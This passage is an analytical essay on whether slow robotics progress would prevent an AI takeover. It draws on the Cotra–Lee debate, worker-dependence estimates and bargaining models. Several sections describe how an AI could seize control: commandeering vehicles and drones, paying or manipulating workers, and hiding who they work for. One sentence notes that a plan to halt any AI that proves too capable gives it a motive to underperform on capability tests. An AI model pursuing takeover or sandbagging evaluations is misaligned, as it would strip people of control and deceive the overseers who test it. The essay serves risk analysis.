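Companies can design new factories to avoid many dexterous steps, but people or robots still have to install the machines, repair them and often load them. Progress in manipulation would make redesign cheaper because fewer steps would have to change.

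The purpose of robotics research is to improve manipulation, so it isn't useful until manipulation improves. But the research can begin without good robots, and each job a robot learns is useful even if robots still can't do others.

Robots building robots is the route that depends most on dexterity. The one-year doubling time applies only when machines can do nearly all the work of making, installing and repairing other machines. People could do the remaining work for the first few doublings, so this growth could start before robots match human hands, but it couldn't continue for long if robots never matched them.

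## Would slow robotics prevent an AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of the world against people's wishes. One reason to doubt that this could happen is that AI has no hands. AI would clearly need robotic manipulation to survive without people, but it might not need it to gain decisive power or to keep that power.

### Gaining power and keeping it

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the idea that it could take over, but he is not convinced by it. He argues that AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do many things for others they have never met, so they might do the same for an AI.

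Machines used to seize power may not need much dexterity either. Vehicles and drones mostly have to navigate, and robots navigate far better than they handle objects. Fisher argues that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do with an army. An automated army would remove that limit, even if people still had to load and repair its machines.

An AI might not need robots with good hands to keep power, because rulers have always had other people to do the manual work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, wrote in a January 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI could plausibly take over and stay firmly in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Coefficient Giving cites Cotra for the stronger claim that no takeover could last unless AI could do without people, but she doesn't claim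 that in the post. Coefficient Giving is right that an AI would endanger itself by harming the people who maintain it. The AI would therefore have a reason to keep those people alive and working, but it could do that without leaving them in charge.

Slow robotics is a much better argument against human extinction than against permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future but may survive and even live comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish these two outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not establish the rest.

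Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, lists four things AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt that goal, control the necessary physical systems, both hide its actions and persuade people to help, and keep operating without people once society began to collapse. Slow robotics makes the last requirement the hardest to meet.

AI Impacts, a research group, makes the related argument that an AI with long-term goals would have a motive not to kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips, because killing them would put those goals at risk. AI Impacts acknowledges that this doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

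### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's post proposes "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, which she hopes is clearer than "artificial general intelligence". AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after everyone suddenly died. The definition includes the chips the AI runs on, the industries that produce and power them, and the robots that maintain those industries.

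The AI would have to repair power stations and data centres just to keep running. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centres to house them. Eventually it would need new science to find substitutes for materials that ran short.

An AI with the knowledge to do all this would not meet the definition if people still did the work. Cotra thinks this is a strength of the definition, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly once they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years.

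AI like today's would not last long without human suppliers. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a new chip plant typically takes three to five years to build. An AI that suddenly lost its suppliers would therefore have little time to spare if it had to build a plant, even if the power stayed on. It could, however, stretch its supply by running fewer chips and saving the others as replacements.

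### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

The journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the milestone with Cotra in Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and their forecasts are decades apart.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Not plausible |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

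Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their control is poor, while Lee doubts that their hands are good enough. Lee expects that going from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. Cotra would extrapolate from production, as forecasters do for solar panels. If companies made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, the year in Cotra's forecast. Ten years is also the low end of Lee's range, so they disagree less about the speed of manufacturing than about whether the prototype already exists, and the evidence from 2026 indicates that it doesn't.

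A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. A million such robots would need 52 million repairs a year, compared with 100,000 if each lasted ten years between repairs. If robots do the repairs, poor durability leaves fewer of them for other work.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Epoch AI notes that most companies that design AI chips send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC instead of trying to reproduce its know-how.

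Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee questions the profit, since replacing a few thousand workers would not necessarily make a plant produce chips any faster. But the interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build new plants in the United States, which seems a strong incentive to train AI on what existing workers know. Still, better robotic hands would not solve this problem by themselves because, as AI Impacts observes, most people have hands that could do the work but would still have to learn how.

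Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, which might include carrying parts to a robot or unloading a self-driving truck. Companies would then expand the whole system, including its human workers. If automation cut the human work needed to make each chip by 99 percent while production grew a hundredfold, chip-making would employ as many people as before.

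The remaining tasks are also scattered. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. A worker in Taiwan can't fix a problem at a mine in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

Both forecasters named evidence that would change their minds. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because engineers could redesign other machines to suit them. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, which is some evidence for Cotra's view. But Lee also wanted to see cheap repairs, and shipment figures don't show how long the robots last at work.

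Cotra's forecast also includes a route to takeover that doesn't depend on robotic hands. A superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find such a technology, but thinks it could take decades. This possibility is a reason not to treat progress in robotics as a complete measure of the danger, though we can't estimate how likely it is from the history of automation.

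### How many people would AI still need?

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. One is based on how many people are needed to sustain an AI population of a given size. She guessed that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, though nobody appears to have counted them.

The number of human workers an AI needs matters because it determines what a hostile AI would have to do. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers needs a functioning society to feed and train them, and it can't rely on all of them to keep a secret. Cotra warns that if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough. Paying 1,000 people a million dollars a year each would cost $1 billion. Paying 20 million people that much would cost $20 trillion, roughly two thirds of the annual output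 of the United States. The danger could therefore grow a great deal while an AI still needed hundreds or thousands of people.

Cotra asked Lee about a population of AIs with millions of robots and about a thousand people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions. Lee thought such a society might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency but would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

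Arithmetic supports Lee's doubts about the figure of 1,000 workers. If AI needs 20 million workers today, automating 99 percent of their work would leave 200,000. Reaching 1,000 would require automating 99.995 percent. Globaia, which maps AI's physical supply chain, lists 394 sites. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four people working ordinary hours, so staffing one post at each site would take about 1,700 people. The real figure would be higher, because power lines and cables run far beyond those sites.

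Globaia's map is a start on the research Cotra wants. It covers 109 stages of production in 15 countries. Of those stages, 32 are chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The next step would be to record how many people each stage employs and which of their tasks machines can't do.

The skill of those workers matters as well as their number. If a technician refused to do a repair, an AI that could talk anyone through it could use almost anyone nearby instead. Twenty million people are well under 1 percent of the world's workforce, so an AI that needed only unskilled workers would have plenty to choose from.

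### Is dependence on workers any protection?

Amodei makes the clearest case against relying on slow robotics to prevent an AI takeover. AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people, or "simply pay" them, to carry out physical tasks for them. They might need to pay only the usual wage. An electrician at a power station would probably keep working if AI had quietly taken over the company's management.

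AI Impacts replies that winning over everyone with the necessary skills, across many countries, would be much harder than persuading a few carefully chosen people. This is a good reply if the takeover is open, because workers could strike or sabotage the equipment, but it is weaker if the workers don't know who they are working for.

A strike would also hurt the strikers, because the power stations that supply data centres supply homes and hospitals too. People may depend on AI as much as it depends on them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch off an AI system and still be reluctant to do so because it has no workable alternative.

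Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to work out how much dependence protects people. Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all. It will agree to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

where *x* is the share of resources people need for that standard of living, *θ* is the fraction of its output the AI could produce without them, and *γ* is the fraction people could destroy in a conflict. If the AI could produce 95 percent of its output alone and people could do it no damage, it would give up at most 5 percent of resources. People who needed 10 percent would end up worse off than before.

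This makes slow robotics look quite valuable. People's leverage depends on how much output AI would lose without them, which can be far more than their share of the work. If people did only 1 percent of the tasks but the chip plants would stop without them, *θ* would be close to zero and their leverage would be large.

But two of Mohseni's other results are less reassuring. An AI that bargains very well needs to give people only enough to keep them working, even if it depends on them completely. Workers it can easily replace have little leverage because they undercut one another. AI coaching could make workers easier to replace with other people, which would weaken their position before robots replaced any of them.

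Mohseni sees delay as the main benefit: "Human leverage over the AI gives humans time." People could use that time to find out whether an AI shares their goals, or to bind it to terms it would still have to keep once it no longer needed people. Mohseni recommends monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its abilities. A plan to halt any AI that proves too capable gives it a reason to do badly on capability tests. Dependence is probably harder to fake, because people can see whether a chip plant runs without its staff.

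AI Impacts also thinks people would notice an AI practising how to make chips or maintain its own power grid. People might not find this suspicious, though, because if Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will run these trials themselves, in public, to save money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that people will help build the first advanced general-purpose robots under AI management. Workers could lose their leverage by doing this work, without anyone forcing or deceiving them.

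Estimates of how long the delay would last also differ. In the introduction to an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. Unskilled workers coached by AI might help at first. Converted factories might well produce many robots within months, but that seems too short a time to build the whole supply chain, since a single chip plant takes years. Any industrial explosion would also start slowly if the first robots were clumsy or often broke down.

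Once an AI no longer depends on people, it could harm them without attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials, so that they struggle to meet basic needs even though the world looks rich. Mohseni accepts that an AI might instead leave people alone if it wants nothing they have.

### What does food processing add?

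An AI that no longer needed people would have no reason to process meat. While it still needed workers, it could feed them foods that are easier to process by machine, such as beans. Evidence from food automation is therefore relevant to a takeover only where mining, maintenance or chip-making requires similar skills.

CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* notes that companies can't wire, cool or commission a data centre without electricians, pipefitters, welders and other manual workers. The table compares some typical tasks with deboning.

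| Task | What it shares with deboning | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling cable through a crawl space | Limp material, hidden obstacles, a different layout each time | Workers can usually try again |
| Replacing a worn seal deep inside a machine | A soft part, often out of sight | Engineers can redesign the machine |
| Clearing a jam in a rock crusher | Irregular pieces in unpredictable positions | Nobody minds if the rock breaks |
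| Digging and crushing quartz | Very little | Machines can treat it in bulk |
| Moving wafers between machines | Very little, though wafers are fragile | Wafers are rigid and uniform |

Repair and installation have the most in common with deboning, especially in old buildings and on equipment designed for human hands. Mining and chip-making require less of this kind of dexterity in normal operation, but their machines break down and have to be repaired. A robot's mistake while repairing a chip-making machine could cost far more than a mistake while deboning a chicken.

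Many plants rejected breast-deboning machines because they wasted meat. An AI with no people to employ could accept that waste, as long as its industries as a whole still produced more than they used up. So food processing is better evidence about how soon companies will find it profitable to replace their workers than about what a determined AI could do without them.

Food processing also shows how many people tend to remain after a job is "automated". Meyn's breast-deboning machine still needs about a quarter as many workers as deboning by hand, and automated evisceration needs up to a fifth as many as manual evisceration. If AI's supply chain shed workers in the same proportions, four or five million of its 20 million would remain. General-purpose robots might replace more of them, because their makers hope to automate odd jobs such as loading, trimming and cleaning. Until they can, an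 AI would need far more people than it could easily bribe or keep quiet.
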